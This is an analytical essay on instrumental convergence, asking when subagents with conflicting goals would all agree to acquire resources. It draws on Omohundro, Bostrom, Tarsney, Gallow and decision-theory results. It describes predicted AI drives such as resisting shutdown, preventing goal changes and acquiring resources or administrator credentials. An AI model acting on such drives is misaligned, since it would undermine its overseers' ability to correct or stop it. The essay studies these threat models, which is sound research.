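# Why subagents with conflicting final goals can unanimously agree to acquire resources

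## What is an agent made of subagents, and when do its members agree?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions according to how it ranks their outcomes. A person deciding where to live, a company and a chess program are all agents. The ranking is usually described by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. These numbers need not measure pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that economists once explained choices by the pleasure they bring, but later took preferences as the starting point and used utility to summarise them.

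An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A cook who wants to serve a good cake wants clean plates only because of the cake, but clean plates also help with serving soup. So do empty counters and money, as *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* points out in a similar restaurant example. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls a goal that serves a wide range of final goals a convergent instrumental goal. One can guess that an agent will have such goals without knowing what it ultimately wants. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects statements that differ on the proposed goals. One lists acquiring resources, self-improvement and resisting shutdown, while another lists survival, resources and technological development.

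These arguments usually picture an agent with one overriding goal, which could be anything. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that humans have no single utility function and that a truly intelligent machine would not have one either. The claim about machines is debatable, but the claim about humans is enough to raise the question of what happens to these arguments when one agent has several conflicting goals.

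### Several agents in one

One way to describe such an agent is as a group. Each part, or subagent, has its own utility function, and together the parts form a coalition that has to settle on one course of action. (The parts are the coalition's members.)

Economists have used this device for individual people. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* uses a pair of selves who must agree to model a decision-maker who is sometimes unable or unwilling to compare two options. Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI and agency, describes himself in *Coalitional agency* as a coalition that respects the wishes of his younger selves, and he sees companies and countries in much the same way. His example of a country is the United States, a coalition of states that has balanced their rights against central power since its founding.

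The case for treating AI systems this way starts from how they learn. A large language model learns to predict what comes next in text by many authors. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat the model as a blend of many predictors, some of which may conflict. This is a way of modelling the network. Whether training produces distinct parts with their own goals is an empirical question that the mathematics doesn't settle.

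### A committee that orders pizza

In his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, proposed a simple decision rule for a committee of subagents. Each member approves a change only if its own utility does not fall, and any member can veto the change.

His example is a committee that holds a pizza and gets offers to swap it for another. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. Each member's utility can be 1 if the pizza has their topping and 0 if it doesn't.

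| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee will trade plain cheese for any of the other three options, and it will trade either single topping for both. But it won't swap one single topping for the other, because the pepperoni member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse.

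The changes the committee accepts are mostly Pareto improvements. A weak Pareto improvement makes at least one member better off and none worse off, while a strict one makes every member better off. Going from plain cheese to both toppings is a strict improvement. Going from pepperoni to both is only a weak one, because the pepperoni member gains nothing from the mushrooms but has no reason to object. The rule also permits changes that leave every member exactly as well off as before, which are not improvements of either kind.

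Because the committee refuses to swap in either direction, its preferences are incomplete. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. The committee prefers neither pepperoni to mushroom nor mushroom to pepperoni, and it isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would be willing to swap in both directions.

A single utility function can't always represent a committee's preferences, even if we give deadlocked options equal utility and add a rule that the committee never trades between ties. That approach works for the four pizzas above, which can be scored 0, 1, 1 and 2. *Why Not Subagents?*, a later essay by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives an example where it fails, in which the two of them share a pizza. Lorell's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 1, 2 and 3, and Wentworth's are 2, 3 and 1. Both would swap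 mushroom for pepperoni. Wentworth vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell vetoes the reverse. They also deadlock between anchovy and pepperoni. If deadlock meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, so those two would have equal utility. But they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so no single utility function fits.

A committee with vetoes avoids the standard objection to inconsistent preferences, which is that someone can exploit an agent who has them. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each trade up. A dealer can keep trading her the same three stamps forever, collecting ten cents each time. This can't happen to the committee, because if it ended up with the same stamp and less money, some member who cared about the money would have lost at one of the trades and would have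 blocked it.

Wentworth's favourite real example was the financial market. Traders accept deals that leave none of them worse off, but they never simply give their wealth to one another. Two markets with the same total holdings can therefore behave differently depending on who owns what, and no single utility function over the total predicts both. He concluded that a committee could replace the single utility maximiser almost anywhere. He and Lorell have since backed away from that conclusion, arguing that members would do better to sign contracts that fill in the missing preferences. A coalition could also vote or bargain over a fair split instead of giving every member a veto. Unanimity is the most demanding of these rules. It is a good test because if members agree when any of them could refuse, the agreement doesn't depend on outvoting anyone.

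### One agent with gaps, or several who must agree

Economists arrived at the same structure from the other side, by asking how to describe one decision-maker who can't rank everything. Their answer is the multi-utility representation: a set U of utility functions such that the agent ranks x at least as high as y exactly when

u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, gives the example of buying a car based on price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. A car is better than another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. If each car is better on a different criterion, the ranking doesn't order them. Leonetti notes that one can read the multi-utility formula as unanimity among a family of agents, each with complete preferences.

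The match with Wentworth's committee is exact in both directions. A coalition ranks x at least as high as y when no member would be worse off with x. Every option then ranks at least as high as itself. If x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z, because this holds for each member's numbers separately. Mathematicians call a ranking with these two properties a preorder. The coalition's ranking is incomplete wherever two members disagree about a pair of options.

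If a single agent's ranking is a preorder, even one with gaps, it always has a multi-utility representation. Evren and Ok proved this, and *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) cites their result along with the converse, that only preorders have one. The representation can be built as a committee with one member for each option z, whose utility is 1 for every option the agent ranks at least as high as z and 0 for every other option. If the agent ranks x at least as high as y, then every member that assigns 1 to y also assigns 1 to x, so no member objects to having x instead of y. If the agent does not rank x that high, the member for y objects, because it assigns 1 to y and 0 to x. The committee therefore reproduces the agent's ranking exactly.

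The invented members are yes-or-no tests, one for each option, and nothing inside the agent has to correspond to them. Because such members are easy to invent, behaviour that looks like a committee's is not evidence that the agent contains one. The equivalence does let us apply results about incomplete preferences to coalitions, and vice versa.

Most choices involve risk, so the useful version of the theorem concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved it in 2004, as Leonetti reports. Suppose the agent's ranking of lotteries is a preorder and satisfies two further conditions. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change how they compare. Continuity requires that a ranking which holds all along a sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit. Then there is a set of utility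 functions such that the agent ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q exactly when p has at least as much expected utility according to every function in the set. (Their proof covers a well-behaved space of outcomes. Leonetti extended the result to lotteries with finitely many possible results, and found that it holds when the possible outcomes are countable and can fail when they are not.)

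The set is also essentially unique. Rescaling a member's utilities doesn't change what the members unanimously approve, and neither does adding a member whose utility is a weighted average of the others', because it will approve whatever they all approve. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, expresses this in terms of weights, where one option is at least as good as another for every member exactly when its weighted sum of the members' utilities is at least as high under every possible weighting. The unanimity rule leaves the weights open, whereas fixing a single weighting would turn the coalition into an ordinary utility maximiser.

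Agreement is more complicated when the members vote on a gamble. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. On a coin toss, she will either gain four apples and lose two oranges, or gain four oranges and lose two apples. On average she gains one apple and one orange, so an apple member and an orange member would both vote for the toss. Yet she doesn't prefer either result to what she already has. Lederman thinks it is implausible to want a lottery when you want none of its prizes more than what you hold, and would sooner give up independence. That objection has some force for a single person, but it seems weaker for a coalition, because each member can sensibly accept a bet that favours it on average. The agreement lasts only until the coin lands, though,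 when one member loses something it would have vetoed losing.

### Why expect agreement about resources?

Conflicting members can sometimes all gain from acting as one, and Lee and colleagues' work on language models gives a rough idea of when. In their model a member is a probability distribution, and its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The composite multiplies the members' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results to sum to one. A member benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the composite than under its own distribution. With only two possible outcomes, two members with different distributions can never both benefit, because any probability one outcome gains, the other loses. With three or more outcomes, both sometimes can. Suppose two members each give 90 percent to the same outcome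 and split the remainder 7 to 3 between two others, in opposite directions. The equally weighted composite puts almost 91 percent on the shared outcome, and both members are slightly better off, even though neither gets its preferred split of the remainder.

That example is encouraging, but it depends on the members wanting largely the same thing. The pizza committee's members don't, and the veto that keeps the committee from ever swapping mushroom for pepperoni would seem to make it passive about many other choices too. It is therefore unclear why we should expect such a coalition to gather resources.

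The usual answer is that resources are a means to different final goals, so the members can agree to acquire them without agreeing on what they are for. Suppose someone offers the committee twenty dollars while it is holding a plain pizza. The pepperoni member could spend the money on pepperoni and the mushroom member could spend it on mushrooms, so neither has an obvious reason to refuse. People make the same argument for keeping options open, since an option that is useless to one member may be what another needs, and for the coalition's survival, since it can't advance any member's goal once it has stopped acting.

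But twenty dollars does a member no good until the coalition spends it. If there is enough for only one topping, the unanimity rule permits either pepperoni or mushroom and doesn't determine which the coalition buys. The money's value to each member depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. The following sections test the claim that the members agree unanimously, starting with the simplest case, an agent with only one goal.

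## Why do more options help almost any single goal?

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep itself running. More computing power would help it play better, and so would money, which it could spend on chess books and tutors (*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, 2013). It also has reasons to improve its algorithms, copy itself and stop anyone from changing its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called these tendencies drives and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless something explicitly counteracts them.

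The same reasoning applies outside chess. Every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, so having more of these resources would help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, extended the argument to companies, committees and bacteria. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems. The drive to keep one's goals is more disputed, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

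Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, asked how a robot should choose if its designers want it to play both chess and checkers, and answered that a utility function can weigh one goal against the other. This merges the two goals into a single ranking before the argument starts, whereas a coalition with vetoes hasn't merged its members' goals.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He claimed that some things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates the claim that these things would help agents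 from the claim that agents will pursue them, and the formal results mainly concern the first.

Even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for many resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep recounting them, as long as it has nothing better to do and loses nothing by checking. But Bostrom also thought that an agent without technology that makes expansion easy might gain too little from expanding to justify the effort, and that one with powerful rivals might find that they had already taken all the resources.

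To show that most goals favour a strategy, one has to compare it with the alternatives, not just with doing nothing. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which will get you there, but so will a $400 one. "Acquire resources" does well in that comparison because it is so general. Showing that most goals favour a particular way of acquiring them is harder.

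### An agent with many regions to exploit

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model. An agent acts on a universe divided into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. The actions available in a region depend on the resources allocated there, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it gets from each region's final state. It picks the best strategy that its resources allow.

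Suppose an agent doesn't care about a region, meaning that the region's state never changes the agent's utility. The region may still offer what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions that gives back whatever resources it needs and yields something extra. Their example is solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. If the agent has enough idle resources to get started, the lunch can't lower its utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's first theorem is that at least one optimal strategy will then extract resources from the region.

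That result is weak, because another optimal strategy may leave the region alone. The second theorem is stronger. If the extracted resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts some. The third theorem extends this to a region the agent does care about, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the agent could lose from changes to that region.

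They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives one region zero weight. As long as the other regions together start with enough 0s, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If the agent gives the region some weight, it still doesn't preserve it, but sets bits there to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0.

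The result depends on some helpful assumptions. Unspent resources do no harm, which economists would call free disposal. Regions affect one another only through the resources they supply. The agent knows what all its actions will do, and it stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes its own survival awkward to represent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Tarsney adds that a theorem about one kind of environment gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations, and he tries to assume less.

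### Choosing between kitchens

Tarsney starts from a decision tree. Suppose a customer chooses which kitchen to phone and then which pizza to order, and chance determines what arrives. The tree branches at each choice and each chance event, and its tips are the final outcomes. A strategy specifies what she will do at every choice she might face. Each strategy gives every final outcome a definite probability, so it gives her a lottery over those outcomes.

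Each kitchen leads to its own smaller tree, t, with a set of available lotteries, L(t). She can also pick her order at random, so the set includes every mixture of the lotteries in it. If her utility function is u, the value of reaching t is the expected utility of the best lottery there:

u(t) = the maximum of u(l) over all lotteries l in L(t).

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, a pepperoni, a mushroom or a plain cheese pizza, and three kitchens:

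- The careless kitchen sends the pizza she ordered half the time, and each of the other two a quarter of the time.
- The specialist always gets a pepperoni order right, but is just as careless with the other two.
- The careful kitchen sends the right pizza 80 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent of the time.

The table gives the best expected utility that four different customers can get from each kitchen.

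| Utility of pepperoni, mushroom, cheese | Careless | Specialist | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.725 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No customer does worse with the specialist than with the careless kitchen, because the specialist's set of lotteries contains the careless kitchen's set, a relation that Tarsney calls inclusion. The mushroom and cheese orders are the same at both. A customer can also get the same odds as the careless kitchen's pepperoni order by ordering one of the specialist's three pizzas at random, with equal chances. This gives pepperoni half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

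For any pair of situations where one set of lotteries contains the other, the agent's best lottery in the smaller set is also in the larger set, so the best lottery in the larger set is at least as good. This is true for every utility function, because the proof doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

Adding options doesn't guarantee that a particular agent gains. The customer who cares only about mushrooms gets nothing from a guaranteed pepperoni pizza. But if the larger set has even one lottery that the smaller set lacks, some agent gains. An available set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its lotteries, so a flat boundary can separate it from any lottery outside it. That boundary corresponds to a utility function that ranks the outside lottery above everything in the set. Slightly different utility functions would also rank that lottery highest, so a range of agents gain.

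The careful kitchen is better than the careless one in a stronger sense. By randomising her order, a customer can get any lottery that gives each pizza at least a 25 percent chance from the careless kitchen, or at least a 10 percent chance from the careful one. The careless kitchen's set of lotteries therefore lies inside the careful kitchen's set without touching its boundary, which Tarsney calls interiority.

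Now every customer gains unless she likes all three pizzas equally. We can take her best lottery from the careless kitchen and move ten percentage points from her least favourite pizza to her favourite. Each pizza still has at least a 15 percent chance, so the careful kitchen offers the new lottery. The change raises her expected utility by a tenth of the difference in utility between the two pizzas. The general proof uses the same kind of shift, with a smaller amount of probability if necessary. There is always room around the best old lottery to move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

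To turn these facts into predictions, Tarsney imagines someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals and draws its utility function at random. He puts three conditions on the draw. It must be symmetric, so that shuffling the same utilities among the outcomes gives an equally likely utility function. It must be regular, so that it doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance. And it must give zero probability to the agent valuing every outcome equally, since such an agent effectively has no goals. The agent maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random.

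His Proposition 1 says that such an agent is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller one when the larger strictly contains the smaller. This is because some agents strictly prefer the larger set, none strictly prefer the smaller, and the rest choose either with equal probability. Proposition 2 says that under interiority the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. This method can't rank the careful kitchen against the specialist, because neither set contains the other, and the second and third customers in the table disagree about which kitchen is better. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle every such comparison for an agent with unknown goals.

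### Survival and free information

If the coalition or the robot stops existing, only one lottery is left to it. Tarsney argues that it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Its options if it survives therefore include that lottery, and in most cases they also extend in every direction around it. This argument takes some idealisation, because an agent that wants to be switched off doesn't get the same outcome by surviving and doing nothing. This explains Omohundro's exceptions.

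Information works in a similar way, because our customer can ignore it when it wouldn't help. Suppose only one of two restaurants is open and she can drive to just one. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the one on the left is open. A friend offers a free tip that is right 80 percent of the time, whichever restaurant is open. Following it raises her chance of finding the open restaurant from 60 to 80 percent. If the tip were right only 55 percent of the time, following it would lower her chance to 55 percent, but she could ignore it and drive to the restaurant on the left.

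This is a case of inclusion because she can ignore the tip. Before she hears it, each action gives her a lottery. Afterwards she can take the same action whatever the tip is, and averaging over the possible tips gives the original lottery. She therefore keeps all her original options and gains every strategy that depends on what she hears. Free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. This result is called Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, though Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931.

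The word "free" implies several conditions. Bostrom points out that the usual model assumes the agent doesn't care about knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't see its internal workings. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a case where the second assumption fails. A predictor has studied the program of an agent that wants only paperclips. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would later hand over one paperclip, the agent has already received 100 paperclips.

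If the agent learns what the prediction was, it gains nothing by handing over the paperclip. It will refuse, and because the predictor will have foreseen this, the agent will end up with no paperclips. If the agent doesn't know the prediction, and treats its own choice as evidence about what was predicted, it will hand over the paperclip and end up with 99. It would therefore give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, unless it could hold itself to a plan made in advance. The case falls outside Tarsney's framework because the chance events in his trees have fixed probabilities that don't depend on the agent's strategy.

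Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false, and that gathering information before acting is rational only when it makes your action depend on the answer to a question. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents choose. It may therefore not apply to a coalition with incomplete preferences.

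### Why money is a harder case

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power are also cases of interiority, since they seem to help with everything, but calls the connection more tenuous. If you survive, you can reproduce the old lottery by doing nothing, and if you gain information, you can reproduce it by ignoring what you learned. If you gain money, you can leave it in the bank, but this reproduces the old lottery only if having the money, and having obtained it, changes nothing else.

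Even that would establish only inclusion. Interiority requires that the money improve the agent's chances whatever it wants, including things that money barely affects. An extra thousand dollars might get the customer a better kitchen, but it won't do much for her if she only wants rain tomorrow. Gathering resources also takes time. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and any detour to accumulate resources would make the milk late. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve such tradeoffs and that his two relations will rarely, if ever, hold exactly. He defends them as useful approximations, in the way that economists learn from games that repeat forever although no real game does.

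### Is the result a tautology?

Gallow thinks that some versions of the claim are true but trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is useful. But birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena would also be useful on the same terms, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to seek those.

Tarsney replies that his theorems are elementary but still have consequences. His definition of power also differs from the one Gallow mocks, because it doesn't refer to the agent's own ends. If an agent strictly prefers the larger set of options, it will give something up to get it. Suppose the customer can either phone the careless kitchen or take a gamble that gives her her least favourite pizza with probability p and otherwise lets her order from the careful kitchen.

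If she cares only about pepperoni, the careless kitchen is worth 0.5 to her and the gamble is worth 0.8 × (1 − p), so she will gamble whenever p is below 37.5 percent. If she likes pepperoni and mushroom equally and gets nothing from plain cheese, the two kitchens are worth 0.75 and 0.9, and she will gamble only if p is below one in six. Every other customer with a preference has a limit between those two. We can therefore predict that she will accept a 10 percent risk, knowing only that she has a preference. If the specialist replaced the careful kitchen, we couldn't predict this, because a customer who wants only mushrooms wouldn't take any risk.

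This seems a good answer to the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't show that real opportunities have the required structure. Gallow notes that a longer menu takes longer to read, and that having more options than other people can make them resentful. In Tarsney's terms, a pepperoni pizza after twenty minutes of deliberation is a different outcome from a pepperoni pizza now, so the longer menu may not include every outcome the shorter one offers. Gallow objects more to the claim about resources than to the claim about options. When he draws an agent's desires at random, he too finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, but none towards acquiring resources.

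Both sides assume that whoever gains the options will also do the choosing. Tarsney's agents are certain they will keep maximising the same utility function at every later choice, but a member of a coalition can't be certain of that. If the mushroom lover shares a phone with someone who always orders pepperoni, switching from the careless kitchen to the careful one cuts her chance of a mushroom pizza from 25 percent to 10 percent.

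## How can members whose goals conflict all gain from the same resources?

The mushroom lover can still gain from the careful kitchen if the two customers change how they order. Suppose she and the pepperoni lover always order one pizza together, and neither gets anything from plain cheese. At the careless kitchen they always ask for pepperoni, and they get pepperoni 50 percent of the time and mushroom 25 percent. At the careful kitchen they could choose at random, with a five in seven chance of asking for pepperoni and a two in seven chance of asking for mushroom. They would then get pepperoni 60 percent of the time and mushroom 30 percent. Both gain because plain cheese, which neither wants, arrives 10 percent of the time instead of 25 percent.

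Tarsney's theorems show only that each of these two would gain from the careful kitchen if the other had no say. Whether both can gain at once depends on what they can do with a single order.

### One policy for all the members

A policy is a complete plan for what the coalition will do. Each policy π gives member i an expected utility, uᵢ(π). A member's individually attainable utility is the highest value of uᵢ(π) over all the policies open to the coalition, which is what the member would get if it alone were in charge. The jointly attainable set contains every combination

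(u₁(π), u₂(π), …, uₙ(π))

that some single policy produces. At the careful kitchen, each customer's individually attainable utility is 0.8. But (0.8, 0.8) isn't jointly attainable, because the two chances can't add up to more than 90 percent.

If the coalition gains some options and loses none, it can still follow every old policy. Every old combination of utilities is therefore still attainable, and no member's individually attainable utility has fallen. But having more options doesn't guarantee a new combination that is better for everyone, and even if there is one, the coalition might choose another. The two customers could switch kitchens and keep ordering pepperoni, which would leave her worse off. A veto protects her from this if it covers how the coalition uses its new options as well as whether it acquires them.

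### Ten units of compute and one thermostat

Two members, one searching for prime numbers and the other forecasting the weather, always split their computing power equally. Each member's utility is the number of units it gets. When their total grows from 10 units to 20, each member's utility rises from 5 to 10.

Two other members share a room. One wants it as hot as possible and the other as cold as possible, so at a temperature of t degrees their utilities are t and −t. Their heating and cooling system can keep the room anywhere from 18 to 22 degrees, and they have settled on 20. A better system widens the range to 10 to 30 degrees.

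| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, if each member had sole control | 10 and 10 | 20 and 20 |
| Compute, with the equal split | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 |
| Room, if each member had sole control | 22 and −18 | 30 and −10 |
| Room, at 20 degrees | 20 and −20 | 20 and −20 |

In both cases, each member could do better than before if it had sole control, but only the members with the computers can both gain while sharing control. An equal split doubles what each of them gets. Other divisions would also pass a unanimous vote as long as each member gets at least 5 of the 20 units, because neither would then lose. If the units were split 17 and 3, the member with 3 would veto the division. Choosing among the acceptable divisions takes a bargaining rule.

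The members who share the room can't find any change that both would approve, because their utilities add up to zero at every temperature and any gain for one is a loss for the other. Tossing a coin to decide who sets the thermostat doesn't help, because their expected utilities also add up to zero. They might accept the better system if they trusted each other to leave the room at 20 degrees, but then the system would be useless to them.

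With the new system, taking over the thermostat is worth 10 degrees to either member instead of 2. This gives them more to fight over, even though they have gained nothing jointly.

### When can everyone gain?

The pizza and the thermostat are both instances of a general rule. Suppose the new options extend the old ones in every direction, the relation that Tarsney calls interiority. Starting from any old lottery, the coalition can then move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Some such shift makes every member strictly better off, unless there are weights w₁, …, wₙ for which

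w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) is the same for every outcome x.

None of the weights may be negative, and at least one must be positive.

If such weights exist, the members can't all gain, because that would raise a total that never changes. If no such weights exist, a standard theorem about linear inequalities implies that some shift of probability raises every member's expected utility.

For the thermostat, equal weights give a total of zero at every temperature. For the two pizza customers, no positive weights give the same total for every pizza. A cheese pizza gives a total of zero, and pepperoni and mushroom pizzas would both match that only if both weights were zero. This is why both customers could gain.

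Suppose a third customer, who wants only plain cheese, joins the order. Every pizza satisfies exactly one of the three, so their utilities add up to 1 whichever pizza arrives. The careful kitchen can no longer help any of them without hurting another. The group is therefore in total conflict, even though no two customers are directly opposed, since any two could both gain at the third's expense.

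Exact opposition between two members is a special case, and small changes to their goals can remove it. Suppose the member who likes heat prefers 25 degrees, the one who likes cold prefers 15, and each loses one unit of utility for every degree away from its preferred temperature. Between 15 and 25 they are still exactly opposed. But if the system is stuck at 28 and a repair would let them lower the temperature to 25, each would gain three units. Both would vote for the repair, even though they would then disagree about whether to lower the temperature further.

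### What growth does to a conflict

The prime searcher and the forecaster compete for resources they can divide, and both always want more. They will disagree about the shares however large the stock becomes, but both shares can rise if it grows.

Other goals concern separate parts of the world. Suppose one member wants to keep a garden watered, which takes 6 units of some resource, and another wants to catalogue a library, which takes 9. Neither cares about the other's project. With only 10 units, they can't fully supply both projects, so they have to argue over how to divide the units. If they acquire 5 more, they can do both, and each member does as well as it would if it controlled all the units. Their goals conflicted only because the resource was scarce, so the conflict ends once they have enough of it.

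Members who want opposite things from the same outcome can't all gain from more resources unless those resources can give each of them a separate outcome. Suppose two members share a room and disagree about its temperature. Money for a wall and a second heater would let them divide it into two rooms, each with its own temperature. That settles the conflict if both care only about the room they sit in, but not if one of them wants the whole building cold to protect the paintings. To predict whether members will agree about a resource, we need to know what it can buy as well as what they want.

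### Do larger groups converge on more general goals?

*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, a forum post, argues that adding members should make a group's behaviour more predictable. Two agents with different goals have a reason to cooperate on any subgoal that helps both. As more agents join, a subgoal has to serve more kinds of goals to interest everyone, so fewer subgoals qualify, and those that do are very general. A larger group can also achieve things that a smaller one can't. Large and diverse groups should therefore pursue the familiar convergent goals, along with better ways to communicate and organise, which help a group as clearer thinking helps an individual.

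The post assumes that the members' goals don't conflict and that working together brings more than proportional returns. It says something similar should still hold if the goals do conflict, but warns that "things get a lot more complicated". This is a serious problem because the argument relies on subgoals that are useful to each member, which isn't enough when members disagree about how to use what they acquire. A more powerful heating and cooling system is useful to both a member who wants heat and one who wants cold, but they have no reason to buy it together.

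Adding members can also remove a joint gain, as the third pizza customer did. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and we draw each member's utility for each outcome independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The direction in which a member would most like to shift probability can be drawn as a point on a circle. Some shift benefits everyone exactly when all the points fit within half of the circle. For n members the chance of this is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which falls from 100 percent for two members to 75 percent for three, 31 percent for five and 2 percent for ten.

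Agreement gets easier as the number of possible outcomes grows, and if there are more outcomes than members, the same random draw almost always leaves room for everyone to gain. Real choices have many possible outcomes, which favours the post's conclusion. But real goals aren't independent random draws. People who argue over a thermostat, for example, usually want different temperatures. The calculation also assumes that the new options extend the old ones in every direction, which is hard to establish for money or compute.

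A reader's comment on *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* gives a case where a shared subgoal divides a group. In *Highlander*, immortals fight one another until one is left, and the survivor wins the power of all the others. They share the subgoal of being the last one alive, which only one of them can achieve.

### Resources that members don't have to split

*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* also suggests that a coalition may prefer resources that every member can use in full, such as administrator credentials, to resources it has to split, such as money. Economists call money a rival good because one person's use of it leaves less for others. A thousand dollars divided among a hundred members comes to ten dollars each, whereas a shared password gives all hundred full access.

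Knowledge often works the same way. Suppose that, instead of acquiring another 10 units of compute, the prime searcher and the forecaster discover a method that halves the compute their calculations need. Each can now do with 5 units what used to take 10. They both gain as much as they would have from doubling the stock, without having to divide any new compute.

This makes unanimous agreement more likely for shareable resources, though there are exceptions. Everyone can know the password to a computer, but they may still compete for time on it. A stock tip loses value as more people trade on it. And if two members want different temperatures, they can both know the password to the thermostat, but they can't both get the temperature they want.

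Tarsney makes a related point about power with the example of friends ordering pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend has absolute power over the order, meaning they can bring about any outcome with certainty, and nobody has less of it because the others have it too. But when people want different things and won't defer to each other, he thinks that power must be "at least partly rivalrous", because you can be sure of getting your way only if nobody else has the power to stop you. He leaves open exactly when seeking power for yourself means taking it from others.

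A coalition whose members all have vetoes is very different from that group of friends, because each member can stop the others. The member who wants heat can't have the power to set the room to 30 degrees if the other can veto it. The gardener and the cataloguer are more like the friends, because once there is enough for both jobs, the gardener gives up nothing by letting the cataloguer run the library.

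### Rawls's primary goods

Political philosophers had a similar debate half a century ago. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing how rich or talented they will be or what they will want from life. To give them something to aim for, he assumes that they would rather have more than less of what he calls primary social goods. These include money, basic rights and freedoms, the chance to hold positions of authority, and the social conditions that let people respect themselves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*. Primary social goods are supposed to be useful whatever a person's aims turn out to be, much like convergent instrumental goals.

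The choice must also be unanimous. Kis (2002) points out in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that each person in Rawls's imagined situation has a veto but nothing to bargain over. The veil leaves everyone with the same information and interests, so a person picked at random could choose for all of them. Like Tarsney's observer who doesn't know an agent's goals, Rawls's chooser can see that more options would probably help, whatever the goals are. The members of a coalition, however, know what they want and can see when an extra resource will serve someone else.

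Rawls also assumes that his choosers aren't envious, and that each tries to get "as high an absolute score as possible" without caring how the others do. The compute example depends on the same assumption. Suppose instead that each member's utility is the number of units it has minus the number the other has. Going from 5 to 10 units each then leaves both at zero. Any unequal division helps one exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the members with the computers would be in the same position as those with the thermostat.

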